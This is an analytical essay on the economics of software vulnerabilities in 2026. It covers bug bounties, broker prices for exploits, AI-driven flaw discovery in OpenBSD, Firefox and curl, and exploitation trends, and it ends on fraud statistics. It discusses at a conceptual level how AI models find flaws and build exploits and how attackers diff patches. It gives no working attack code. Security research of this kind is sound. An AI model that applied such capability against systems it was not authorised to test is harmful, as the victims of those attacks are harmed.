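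Zrahia and colleagues argue that researchers would have found many more distinct flaws if more companies had opened bug bounty programs. If companies had kept paying for the usual share of reports, the number of paid reports would have more than doubled. That assumes the newcomers were good enough to find flaws that others had missed, which we cannot tell from the duplicate reports.

Most of the newcomers soon left. The people who had joined during the first months of the pandemic submitted 89% fewer reports a year later, while reports from earlier groups fell by 43% to 62% in their second year. Jobs had returned, and the newcomers had also learned that five out of six valid reports earned nothing.

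### What brokers pay for exploits

Researchers can also sell to an exploit broker, a company that buys working attacks and resells them, often to governments, without telling the software maker. Brokers advertise far higher prices than bounty programs pay. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collected public price lists as of early 2026. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered $5 million to $7 million for a chain of exploits that takes over an iPhone without the owner tapping anything. It offered $1.5 million for a full attack on desktop Chrome and $100,000 for an exploit against a Cisco or Fortinet firewall.

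TrendAI, which runs a bug bounty program and a hacking contest, estimates that brokers offer 20 to 40 times its contest prizes for attacks on phones. Google's largest single bounty was $605,000, paid in 2022 for a chain of five Android flaws, according to ForkLog. The total Google paid in bounties in 2025, about $17 million, would have bought two of the most expensive iPhone exploits on Crowdfense's price list.

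These prices are offers and may differ from what brokers pay. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has advertised $20 million, and that its chief executive claimed competitors also paid more than their outdated public lists suggested. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an essay on this market, classifies brokers' asking prices as reported and the prices governments pay directly as inferred.

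Court cases occasionally reveal a real transaction. Peter Williams, an executive at a unit of the US defense contractor L3Harris, stole eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to The Hacker News (2026). That averages at most $500,000 per component. The deal also included continuing technical support, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*, so this figure is not the price of the code alone.

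### What a high price can mean

A high price shows that buyers want more exploits than sellers will provide cheaply, but not why sellers are few. Suppose that 20 people can build a certain exploit and all of them would sell it. In another market, 2,000 people can build it, but only one in a hundred would sell it. Both markets have 20 sellers, so the price could be the same, even though a hundred times as many people in the second market have the skill. As with World A and World B, a tool that spread the skill would matter far more in the first market than in the second.

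Legal risk can also raise the price. Many researchers sell exploits lawfully, but a seller who risks prison will want to be paid for that risk as well as for their time. A US court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and other property, according to Security Affairs' *Former U.S. Defense contractor executive sentenced for selling zero-day exploits*. In February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, which makes dealing with it riskier.

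Conscience can have a similar effect, though it is hard to measure. If a researcher takes a $250,000 contest prize when a broker is offering $5 million, conscience may explain only part of the difference, because the broker may also want a more reliable product and months of support. Even Williams had limits, according to his lawyer, who told Zetter in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that Williams sold only the tools he thought "least likely to create harm".

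Buyers also pay for secrecy. Once the maker learns of a flaw and fixes it, the exploit loses most of its value, so a broker will pay much more than a company that plans to publish the flaw. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* calls exclusivity the whole source of a flaw's value and argues that rising prices show the best flaws are still scarce.

Exploit prices have risen. Crowdfense's top offer went from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Difficulty probably explains part of this, because modern phones have layered defenses and an attacker usually needs several flaws that work together. But governments with larger budgets could also raise prices. Sales data would help separate these explanations, since higher demand should increase the number of exploits sold and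 greater difficulty should reduce it, but brokers don't publish how many they buy.

Comparing prices across targets gives better evidence about difficulty than the price of a phone exploit alone. TrendAI points out that attackers have used a single exploit for a firewall or similar device against hundreds of victims, yet brokers offer a small fraction of what they offer for phone exploits. Firewall exploits are probably cheaper because they are easier to find or build, although buyers may also value secretly following one person more than entering a company's network.

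HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes older research that the company did with economists and policy researchers from MIT and Harvard. They concluded that price alone does not control this market, and that encouraging better tools for finding flaws depletes attackers' secret stockpiles more efficiently than relying on bounties. Better tools let both attackers and defenders find more flaws in the same number of hours, and attackers can no longer use the flaws that defenders find and fix.

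AI-assisted search tools can lower the price of a secret software flaw without making anyone more willing to sell it. Margin Research's *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) uses the term "half-day" for a flaw that is still secret but is in software that people now routinely search with AI. The flaw is still valuable to an attacker, but a buyer has to expect that someone else will soon find it.

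## What cheap AI search found in old software

In 2026, AI made it far cheaper to search large amounts of code for security flaws. Much of that code was years or decades old and had contained the flaws all along, so the year is a natural experiment on why nobody had found them. Finding little would have meant that few flaws were left, or that finding them took an insight AI lacked. The searches found thousands, so difficulty had been keeping people from finding them.

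It is harder to tell whether labor or expertise had been missing, because an AI system supplies both. Comparing models helps. If a weak, cheap model finds the same flaws after enough attempts, the obstacle was mostly effort. If it keeps failing where a stronger model succeeds, skill was also a barrier.

### Sparse or dense flaws

Security researchers had argued for years about how many flaws software contains. The security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether they are sparse or dense. Fixing a flaw leaves attackers with noticeably fewer if flaws are sparse, but if they are dense, attackers can simply find another. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) argues that flaws are sparse in a few programs that experts have studied intensively, such as the Chrome browser, but that the world has so much other code, and it changes so quickly, that fixing flaws hardly reduces the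 total.

How often two teams independently find the same flaw is a clue to how many flaws a program has. Suppose it has N flaws, all equally easy to find, and each team finds 100 of them. On average, the teams will have 100 × 100 ÷ N flaws in common, so if 10 flaws appear on both lists, N is about 1,000. In practice, some flaws are easier to find than others, and if both teams find mostly the easy ones, their lists overlap more and the estimate of N is too low. If the teams search different parts of the program, their lists overlap less and the estimate is too high.

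Before AI, people searching separately for software flaws found fairly few of the same ones. Ablon's RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* examined 207 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws the group was keeping secret. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years, and a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years.

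*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap. Among more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, 12.7% had at least two independent discoverers, with rates ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. The two studies measured different things, since Herr and colleagues compared people who had all reported their finds, while Ablon compared one secret collection with what the public knew. The rate also depends on how duplicates are counted. An earlier version of *Taking Stock* gave a higher rate for Chrome, partly because Google's testing software had filed duplicates of its own.

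Ablon suggests that the rate of rediscovery may be low because flaws are so dense that searchers rarely land on the same one, or because flaws are hard to find. It may also be low because few people are looking. Ten times as many searchers would produce more rediscoveries in the same code, even if the number of flaws and the skill needed to find them stayed the same.

In March 2026, Ptacek argued that "a scarcity of elite attention" had done a great deal to protect software, alongside well-built defenses. Experts neglected duller programs, and many of these had never been tested with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge amounts of random input to see whether it crashes. The findings with the most impact in his own career had tended to be boring ones. If he is right, most software was full of flaws that an able person could have found with enough time, and AI agents would soon be able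 to spend that time looking.

### What the searches found

Ptacek drew on an early result from Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, and his colleagues, who had used the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model to find 500 high-severity flaws. Carlini told Ptacek that he gave the model the same short request for every file in a project, then had it check each of its own reports. Nearly all the reports held up. Ptacek thought anyone could write the necessary scripts in 15 minutes.

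Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported thousands more flaws that the model rated high or critical. Contractors checked 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years, although researchers had written papers on how to test such libraries.

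The OpenBSD search took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the flaw, which experts had missed for 27 years, cost under $50. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, uses that figure to put the cost of finding a critical flaw at tens of dollars. But nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so it is fairer to count the cost of the whole search. The search also produced several dozen other findings, which brings the cost to several hundred dollars each, before paying anyone to check them. That is still cheap, since $20,000 buys five weeks of an expert's time at $100 an hour.

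The effort required explains a lot about why people hadn't found this flaw. A person would have had to read a great deal of unpromising code, in an operating system with a reputation for having few flaws, for a small chance of finding one. But the flaw was also subtle, and the cost of the search does not show whether an average programmer would have recognized it.

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox in a typical month of 2025, then 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) breaks down the April total.

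| Source of the bugs Firefox fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods inside Mozilla | about 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |

AI found at least four-fifths of the bugs. Mozilla's older internal methods found about as many as they might have in an ordinary month, so Firefox probably hadn't suddenly become worse.

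Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, and at least two of the bugs it fixed that spring were 15 or 20 years old. Experts had studied Firefox for years, so Errata Security's argument implies that it should have had few flaws. Flaws were probably more common there than people thought, and the count probably also includes many that an attacker could not have used. Mozilla treats certain kinds of crash as dangerous without building an exploit to check, and an attacker usually needs several flaws to get through the browser's layers of protection.

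Mozilla already employed people who could understand and fix such bugs, which suggests that its engineers lacked time more than ability. But understanding a flaw in a finished report is easier than noticing it among millions of lines of code. The monthly totals are also hard to interpret because several things changed at once. Mozilla credits its own improved methods as well as better models, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Anthropic was also giving defenders up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the price of searching fell as the number of people searching rose.

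Neither skill nor effort made a difference against one change to Firefox's design. Outside researchers had escaped one of the browser's protective layers, and Mozilla responded by changing the design so that their whole approach would fail. Mozilla's logs showed that the AI tried that approach many times without success.

Later searches covered much more software. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, scanned 3,915 open-source projects and found 14,090 new vulnerabilities, about 3.6 per project. By comparison, Google's automated testing service, OSS-Fuzz, helped find and fix 10,000 in 1,000 projects from 2016 to 2023. Most of the projects Unit 42 scanned can't have received nearly as much expert attention as Chrome. This is good evidence for Ptacek's argument and for the second half of Errata Security's argument, that the world's code as a whole contains an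 enormous number of flaws.

### Whether weaker models could have done it

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because it considered the model unusually dangerous. Critics replied that cheaper models could already do much the same. They were arguing about how to release AI systems, but their tests also help distinguish the role of skill from that of effort.

AISLE, which sells AI searches of this kind, gave small, cheap models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had publicized. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models recognized a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). Only one model fully described the OpenBSD flaw, a second came close, and another classified the code as sound.

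AISLE had already picked out the right function, a short section of a program that does one job, and told the models what it was for. Fort says the test does not show that small models could find the flaws unaided. He argues that a well-designed system can narrow the search first, and that many adequate models looking everywhere will do better than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

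Models that can find flaws also raise false alarms. AISLE showed six models the FreeBSD function three times each after its developers had fixed it, and the models wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 trials. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are flawed, and a model flags all 10 along with two-thirds of the rest. Someone would have to check 6,670 reports to find the 10 flaws. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms than the fixed function, which closely resembles the flawed one, but even a 5% rate would produce about 500 false alarms. The search would be cheap, but experts would still have to spend time checking the reports unless another model could do so reliably.

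Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested models without most of that help. The company, which also sells code-scanning tools, gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the whole file containing a flaw and eight attempts each to find it. None gave a fully correct account of either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw. When Semgrep showed the models only the function containing the flaw, the three leading commercial models recognized the FreeBSD flaw every time. The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult. Opus 4.6 explained it fully in one attempt and mostly in the other seven, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it all eight times.

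Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't do something. A model that succeeds in one run out of ten will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, but it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 runs. Anthropic's OpenBSD search used a thousand runs, though it spread them over many files. For a machine, a low success rate is partly a problem of effort that more runs can overcome, as long as someone can recognize the successful run.

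How people organize a search can matter as much as how many times they run it. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a test that used models anyone could buy. According to *Public Models Reproduce Key Anthropic Mythos Vulns*, a summary of Vidoc's work, the system split each file into pieces and had a model examine one piece at a time. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs of this test, but missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. The model was evidently capable of finding the flaw, but had to be directed to smaller pieces of code.

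Rankings also change with the type of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* compares 17 setups by the share they found of one common type, in which a web application fails to check whether a user may see a record. Mythos came 15th. Semgrep cautions that it scored Mythos by a different method, and that Mythos was set up to look for many other types of flaw at the same time.

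The FreeBSD flaw therefore seems to have gone unfound because of the effort of searching, since even very weak models recognized it when given the right function. The OpenBSD flaw took more skill to recognize, since most weak models missed it even when given the function, but that skill was not unique to Mythos.

There is better evidence of a skill barrier in building exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 flaws that it had found in an earlier version of Firefox, and it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the test with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. Opus 4.6 might have needed roughly ninety times as many attempts to do as well, or more if its two successes were the easiest cases. Fort agrees that the strongest models are most clearly ahead in inventive exploit building, although AISLE only asked its small models to describe an attack,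 not to carry one out.

Carlini and colleagues also report that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos for a serious exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. An expert could perhaps have built the same exploit in a few weeks, so Mythos would mainly reduce the effort an expert needs. It removed a skill barrier for the engineers, who would otherwise have had to learn a new profession. But they were engineers at an AI company, so their success is weaker evidence of what someone with no technical background could do.

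Some veteran researchers who spoke to Ptacek expected skill to keep mattering. One thought layered defenses would keep flaws hard to exploit even when they are easy to find. Another expected AI to produce variations on well-documented methods and pointed out that experts have never written down many of their techniques.

### One program under repeated search

curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, is a hard test because people had already searched it so thoroughly. It has more than 20 billion installations and about 176,000 lines of code, and its developers have rewritten the average line about four times. In May 2026, a Mythos scan reported five vulnerabilities in it. The maintainers confirmed one, of low severity. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing.

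In the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan, reports from other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, including probably a dozen or more for confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledges that the first tools had easier bugs to find. After curl's developers fixed the flaw from the Mythos scan, AISLE searched the program and found six more vulnerabilities. AISLE, quoted in SecurityWeek, says that curl's easy bugs are long gone and that the rest are in old or easily forgotten parts of the code.

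The single flaw found in the Mythos scan was a poor measure of how many remained. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new scanning service to find what Stenberg calls one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. In November, the same service reported 45 more suspected flaws. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Another report was wrong, and its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it described.

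By then the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. It had published 188 in its entire history up to May of that year, including some of those 81. curl therefore had many more flaws than decades of expert attention had suggested, but few of the new ones were serious. This fits the idea that flaws are sparse in well-studied software only if the idea is limited to flaws that would do real damage.

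Stenberg's experience also suggests that effort was the main obstacle. The AI tools find new instances of familiar mistakes, and as of May he had not seen them find a new kind of vulnerability. People already knew how to recognize these mistakes but hadn't checked every place where one might occur. According to Stenberg, "anyone with time and some experimental spirits" can now find security problems.

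### What happened to bug bounties

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, after a long run of worthless AI-written ones. Higher pay usually brings somewhat more reports, so ending payment should have reduced them. Yet in Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, the worthless reports give way around March to what he calls "high quality chaos", a flood of reports that were mostly worth reading.

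A drop in the effort a task takes can outweigh the loss of a reward for doing it. Suppose public credit for finding a flaw in curl is worth $200 to a researcher's career. If the search takes 40 hours, that comes to $5 an hour, and few experts will bother. Even with no bounty, the credit comes to $100 an hour if AI cuts the researcher's own time to two hours.

The timing leaves some room for doubt because curl, which had moved its reports to a different website when it ended the bounty, returned to its old system on March 1 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). Easier submission could have increased the number of reports, but it would not explain why they became more accurate.

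By autumn, an "avalanche" of reports had overloaded curl's main maintainers, Stenberg writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, so that more volunteers can help. That gives attackers a little more time to exploit those flaws before a fix reaches users. Stenberg accepts the risk because he sees no other way for the project to cope.

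On October 1, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty program for open-source software. Automated submissions had risen sharply, and Google said the vast majority were invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). In March, Google had already complained about reports with invented explanations and reports of genuine coding errors in places where they did no harm. It had responded by requiring stronger proof for some reports and ending rewards for some minor flaws.

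Google's own AI systems did much better. One of them found more than 500 flaws of a single type in the company's web applications. The contrast suggests that the ability to tell a real flaw from a plausible description of one was still scarce. People who had that ability, or a system that tests each finding, could make good use of cheap search, while others could now send in far more bad reports.

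Cash rewards may have increased the number of wrong reports. If a report costs 50 cents to generate and has a 1% chance of earning $500, its expected payout is $5, so sending in hundreds is profitable even if almost all are wrong. curl had stopped paying rewards by the time the reports it received improved, but the models had also improved by then.

The Internet Governance Project expected cheap discovery to lower what companies pay for each flaw, and checking that repairs are correct to become the scarce work. It cites a test of AI-written fixes for 63 real crashes. The best systems repaired about 71% properly, but researchers found only by manual review that around 20% of these systems' fixes were wrong despite passing every automated check. When Anthropic announced Mythos, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the possible vulnerabilities the model had found.

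## Whether more known flaws led to more attacks

AI uncovered thousands of flaws in 2026, which should have led to more attacks if attackers had been short of flaws to use. In the first half of the year, published flaws increased much faster than exploited ones, which fits better with attackers already having as many as they wanted. From August, exploited flaws increased quickly too.

Most of the evidence counts the distinct flaws that attackers have used at least once, not the number of attacks. A flaw that spies used against one embassy counts the same as one that criminals used against ten thousand companies.

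### Google's count of exploited flaws

Researchers and software makers published 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), cited by Greig in *Google* (2026). Google also counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both published and attacked from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

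That works out at 10.6 a month in 2025 and 17.6 a month in 2026, an increase of 67%. The subheading of *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts the growth at "almost 100%". But the article's own monthly averages rose by 71%, from 10.5 to 18, while the number of published flaws doubled.

Google attributes the rise to attackers quickly exploiting particular high-risk flaws, not to a surge in zero-days. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that zero-days rose from about eight a month to 11. Subtracting these from the totals shows that n-days rose from about three a month to seven.

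Attackers made more use of flaws that anyone could read about. If they had mainly lacked secret flaws and AI had begun supplying them, we would expect zero-days to have risen most, rather than attacks through known flaws. The zero-day figures are uncertain, though. August had 22, while the other seven months averaged about nine, and one high month is too little to establish a trend. The recent figures may also grow, because victims can take a long time to notice an attack through a flaw nobody knows about.

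### How many AI-found flaws attackers have used

The security company VulnCheck checked 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI against its records of attacks (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the same as the 1.4% rate for all flaws in the first half of 2026. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%.

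Defenders found and reported these flaws, so in many cases the software maker had a fix ready before attackers heard of the problem. The low exploited share therefore doesn't show that attackers passed up 99% of their opportunities. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws and attackers would use 200 of them. If users install fixes for 190 of those before anyone has a working exploit, attackers will use only 10. The exploited share will be 1%, even though attackers would have used 20% of the flaws without the fixes.

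The sample also leaves out the most worrying cases, flaws that criminals find with AI, because criminals do not report them for credit. If someone else later discovers the attack, the flaw will enter the records with no sign that AI was involved.

Many other AI-found flaws are still secret. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its program for using Mythos Preview to find flaws on behalf of defenders. Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published vulnerabilities, and attackers had used one of those. The other 22,893 findings can't be used to judge whether attackers are holding back, because attackers can't choose to ignore a flaw they have never heard of. Garrity, however, takes these figures as a sign that the danger has been overhyped.

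The 1.3% figure is better evidence on the narrower question of whether attackers find AI-discovered flaws more useful than others. So far they don't seem to. This is slightly surprising, because Google found that 50% of likely AI-discovered flaws let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks the difference largely reflects what researchers choose to examine with their tools.

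Attackers can move fast when an AI-found flaw does suit them. An AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which support staff use to control other people's computers. Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups followed within the week. None of the six groups needed the skill to find the flaw themselves.

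### The argument that attackers already have enough

On April 7, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security veteran Jeremiah Grossman published *The AI Vulnerability Surge That Doesn't Change a Thing* (Grossman, 2026). It argues that making flaws easier to find would barely matter, because the supply of flaws or exploits has never been the limit on attacks. According to Grossman, companies already have long backlogs of unfixed flaws, yet attackers have only ever used 1% to 2% of all known ones. Profit-seeking criminals repeat what works, and stolen passwords, deceptive emails and old flaws on forgotten machines still work.

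Grossman has a commercial interest in this view. His company, Root Evidence, aims to help customers eliminate the small share of flaws that attackers use, and that service is more attractive if the others are harmless. But his argument fits Florêncio and Herley's finding that criminals leave many open weaknesses alone because exploiting them isn't profitable.

Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports a similar explanation from researchers at Talos, the threat research unit of the networking company Cisco. Attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and they can use the same ones against many organizations, so another flaw that reaches the same targets is of little use to them.

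Grossman's evidence shows what attackers chose given the time and skill that attacks required then. He suggests that they may prefer the tools they have, or that there may be too few attackers to use everything available. Either could change if AI makes exploits much quicker to build or lets less skilled people attack. Grossman expects attackers to adapt once defenders block their existing methods.

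### Faster use of published flaws

AI may help attackers more with flaws that are already public than with finding new ones. When a software maker releases a fix, attackers can compare the new version with the old one, and the lines that changed usually show where the flaw was. Attackers then have a few lines to search instead of millions, but they must still work out how to reach the flaw and build an exploit before too many users install the fix. AI can help with each of these steps.

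Building an exploit faster also increases the attacker's reward. If users install a fix at a steady pace over 30 days, an exploit that takes 20 days to build will be ready when a third of them are still vulnerable, while one that takes three days will be ready when 90% are. The faster exploit costs less to build and has 2.7 times as many potential victims.

Attackers appear to have become quicker to exploit flaws after publication. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) groups exploited flaws by the time between publication and the first evidence of an attack. The table compares the first half of 2026 with half of the total for 2025.

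| Time from publication to first evidence of an attack | Half of the 2025 total | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day, or before publication | 127 | 114 |
| 1 to 31 days | 40 | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days | 114 | 156 |
| More than a year | 160 | 148 |

Attacks that began in the first month after a flaw was published, excluding the first day, nearly doubled. Attacks on flaws that were still secret or brand new fell slightly. Google's data show the same pattern, although VulnCheck counts many more flaws, a third of them in website-building systems such as WordPress.

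Total early use of flaws rose less than this suggests. Garrity found that, of the flaws published in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 within 31 days, close to 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Quick attacks on published flaws may therefore have partly replaced attacks that would have begun before publication.

The security company Rapid7 found even shorter delays in the third quarter of 2026, when attackers took an average of three days to exploit high-severity flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck's median was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Both figures can be right because Rapid7 followed 43 serious, newly exploited flaws, while VulnCheck's list includes flaws that had been public for years before anyone attacked them.

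It is much less certain that AI caused the change. Google says only that attackers may be finding AI useful for analyzing fixes. In 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked, attackers made practical use of AI, but people still chose the targets. Christiaan Beek, who leads Rapid7's intelligence work, says company boards mistake a real explosion in the discovery of flaws for a rise in exploitation that "hasn't materialized". The 8% figure could be too low, because investigators usually see the finished attack but not the tools used to prepare it.

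### What a flaw costs each side

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, explain why a fall in the cost of finding flaws need not produce an equal rise in attacks. They use "bugonomics" for the study of what it costs to find, prove and fix flaws, and who gains from each step. For a defender, the cost of a confirmed flaw is

cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of searching + cost of checking) ÷ (number of reports × share confirmed)

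Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports from an early AI search for flaws in Firefox, and 22 proved to be vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that checking a report takes an expert half an hour to two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour. Checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or roughly $250 to $2,500 for each confirmed vulnerability. Even if the search were free, the defender would still have to pay for the checking, then write, test and release a fix.

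Attackers don't have to repair anything, and one good flaw may be enough. But they need an exploit that works reliably against real targets, preferably without anyone noticing. Anthropic spent about $4,000 to get two Firefox exploits from Opus 4.6, but they were crude and worked only in a test version of the browser with some of its protections removed.

Attackers also compare exploiting a software flaw with other ways to break in. Pesoli and colleagues cite a Verizon study in which attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 20% of breaches, stolen credentials in 22%, and phishing, or deceptive messages, in 16%. In a different set of cases, the security company Mandiant found that vulnerabilities were the most common route, at 33%. Software flaws are therefore important to attackers, but attackers also have good substitutes for them.

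A better attack tool can go unused for a long time if criminals have a cheaper substitute. Suppose a criminal can break into a company with either a $500 stolen password or a $20,000 exploit. If AI cuts the price of the exploit to $2,000, the criminal will still buy the password, and the attack records will show no change. If the price falls to $200, the criminal will switch to the exploit. Attacks that exploit flaws will then rise sharply, but the total number of break-ins may rise much less, because many of these attacks would have happened anyway with stolen passwords.

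Public records also omit some of the most valuable attacks. Governments and their suppliers use expensive exploits sparingly, against targets that rarely publish what happened. Pesoli and colleagues therefore argue that the rarity of zero-days in ordinary breach data doesn't show that they are of little use. They expect AI to affect mainly defenders in the near term, by giving them far more reports to check and fixes to release. But they acknowledge that future systems could leave defenders less time to react, even to flaws that are already public.

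### What changed in the autumn

CISA keeps a public list of security flaws that it knows attackers have exploited. In the first quarter of 2026, additions to the list were roughly in line with 2025, according to Cisco Talos (2026). By the end of June they were up 13%, which Cisco Talos called fairly flat compared with the growth in published flaws. By the end of September they were up 37%, while published flaws were up 105%. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) concluded from those two figures that discovery is not the same as exploitation.

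The list had begun to grow more quickly than the cumulative figures suggest. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts additions by month, up to November 27.

| Period | Added in 2025 | Added in 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 152 | 172 | 13% |
| August | 15 | 31 | 107% |
| September | 16 | 43 | 169% |
| October | 31 | 36 | 16% |
| November 1 to 27 | 10 | 42 | 320% |

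From August 2026 onward, CISA added 152 flaws, up from 72 in the same months of 2025. The increase is partly because those months of 2025 were quiet. But over the three years to August 2026, CISA added an average of 18.9 flaws a month and never more than 32, according to SOCRadar's *CVE trends September 2026* (2026). It added more than 32 in each of September, October and November 2026.

The number of published flaws was still growing faster than additions to CISA's list. Cisco Talos (2025) projected about 47,000 published flaws for 2025, or 3,900 a month, and Google's figure for August 2026 was about 2.7 times that average. Additions to CISA's list were at about 2.1 times the previous year's level. The gap between the two growth rates was much smaller than in the first half of the year, which counts against Grossman's prediction that easier discovery would change nothing.

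A delay between publication and attack may explain the timing. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that Microsoft published about 100 vulnerabilities a month before June, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had exploited three of the September flaws, and one of the October flaws by the time Microsoft published them. These low counts are reassuring about zero-days, but they were taken too early to include most attacks that start after a fix is released.

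CISA's list has weaknesses too. CISA adds a flaw only when it has evidence of an attack, so the list lags behind attacks and depends on how hard people look for them. Of 61 exploited flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers try on its decoy computers in the first half of 2026, only 12 were on the list. The list could also grow without any increase in victims, if defenders fixed flaws faster and attackers had to switch to new ones more often.

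Ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment, show no such increase. CISA has linked 28 of the 2026 additions to ransomware, compared with 29 in the same period of 2025, though it may later link some of the newest ones too. Still, if a shortage of usable flaws had been holding these gangs back, they would have had strong financial reasons to use the new ones. Ransomware also depends on ways of collecting payment, which AI search doesn't improve.

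Attackers have had little time with the best tools. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and AI companies can refuse or ban customers who misuse their models, but they can't stop someone who has downloaded a model and runs it privately. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how far freely downloadable models trail the best ones in cybersecurity. If that lag holds for Mythos Preview, the ability it had in April would have become available to anyone only in October or November.

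VulnCheck's figures end in June and Google's in August, so neither shows much about what attackers do once such ability is widely available. The increase on CISA's list also began too early for downloadable models of that quality to have caused it. Attackers may instead have been using weaker models, paid services or simply the larger supply of published flaws.

If skill had been the main barrier, some groups that had never used a zero-day should use one in 2027, and the number of victims should rise along with the number of exploited flaws. If effort had been the barrier, the same experienced groups should attack more often and also go after duller targets, such as the routers and hospital equipment that Ptacek described. If attackers already had all the flaws they wanted, they might use newer ones, but the number of victims should stay about the same.

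A flat number of victims would still be hard to interpret, because defenders have the same tools and may be fixing flaws in time. Old routers and other devices whose makers no longer issue fixes would give a cleaner test, because AI can find flaws in them as easily as anywhere else and nobody will fix them first. If attackers mostly leave those devices alone too, better defense can't be the reason.

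## How fraud responds to rewards, enforcement and better tools

Nearly any adult could attempt a simple fraud, so fraud is a good case for studying how people respond when the reward, the opportunity or the chance of punishment changes while skill stays the same. It is also common enough for researchers to measure the response.

### How common fraud is

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up 17% from 2024 (HSToday, *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*). Reported losses rose 26% to $20.877 billion (Help Net Security, *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*, 2026). About 453,000 of the complaints concerned fraud, with losses totaling $17.7 billion and averaging about $39,000 each.

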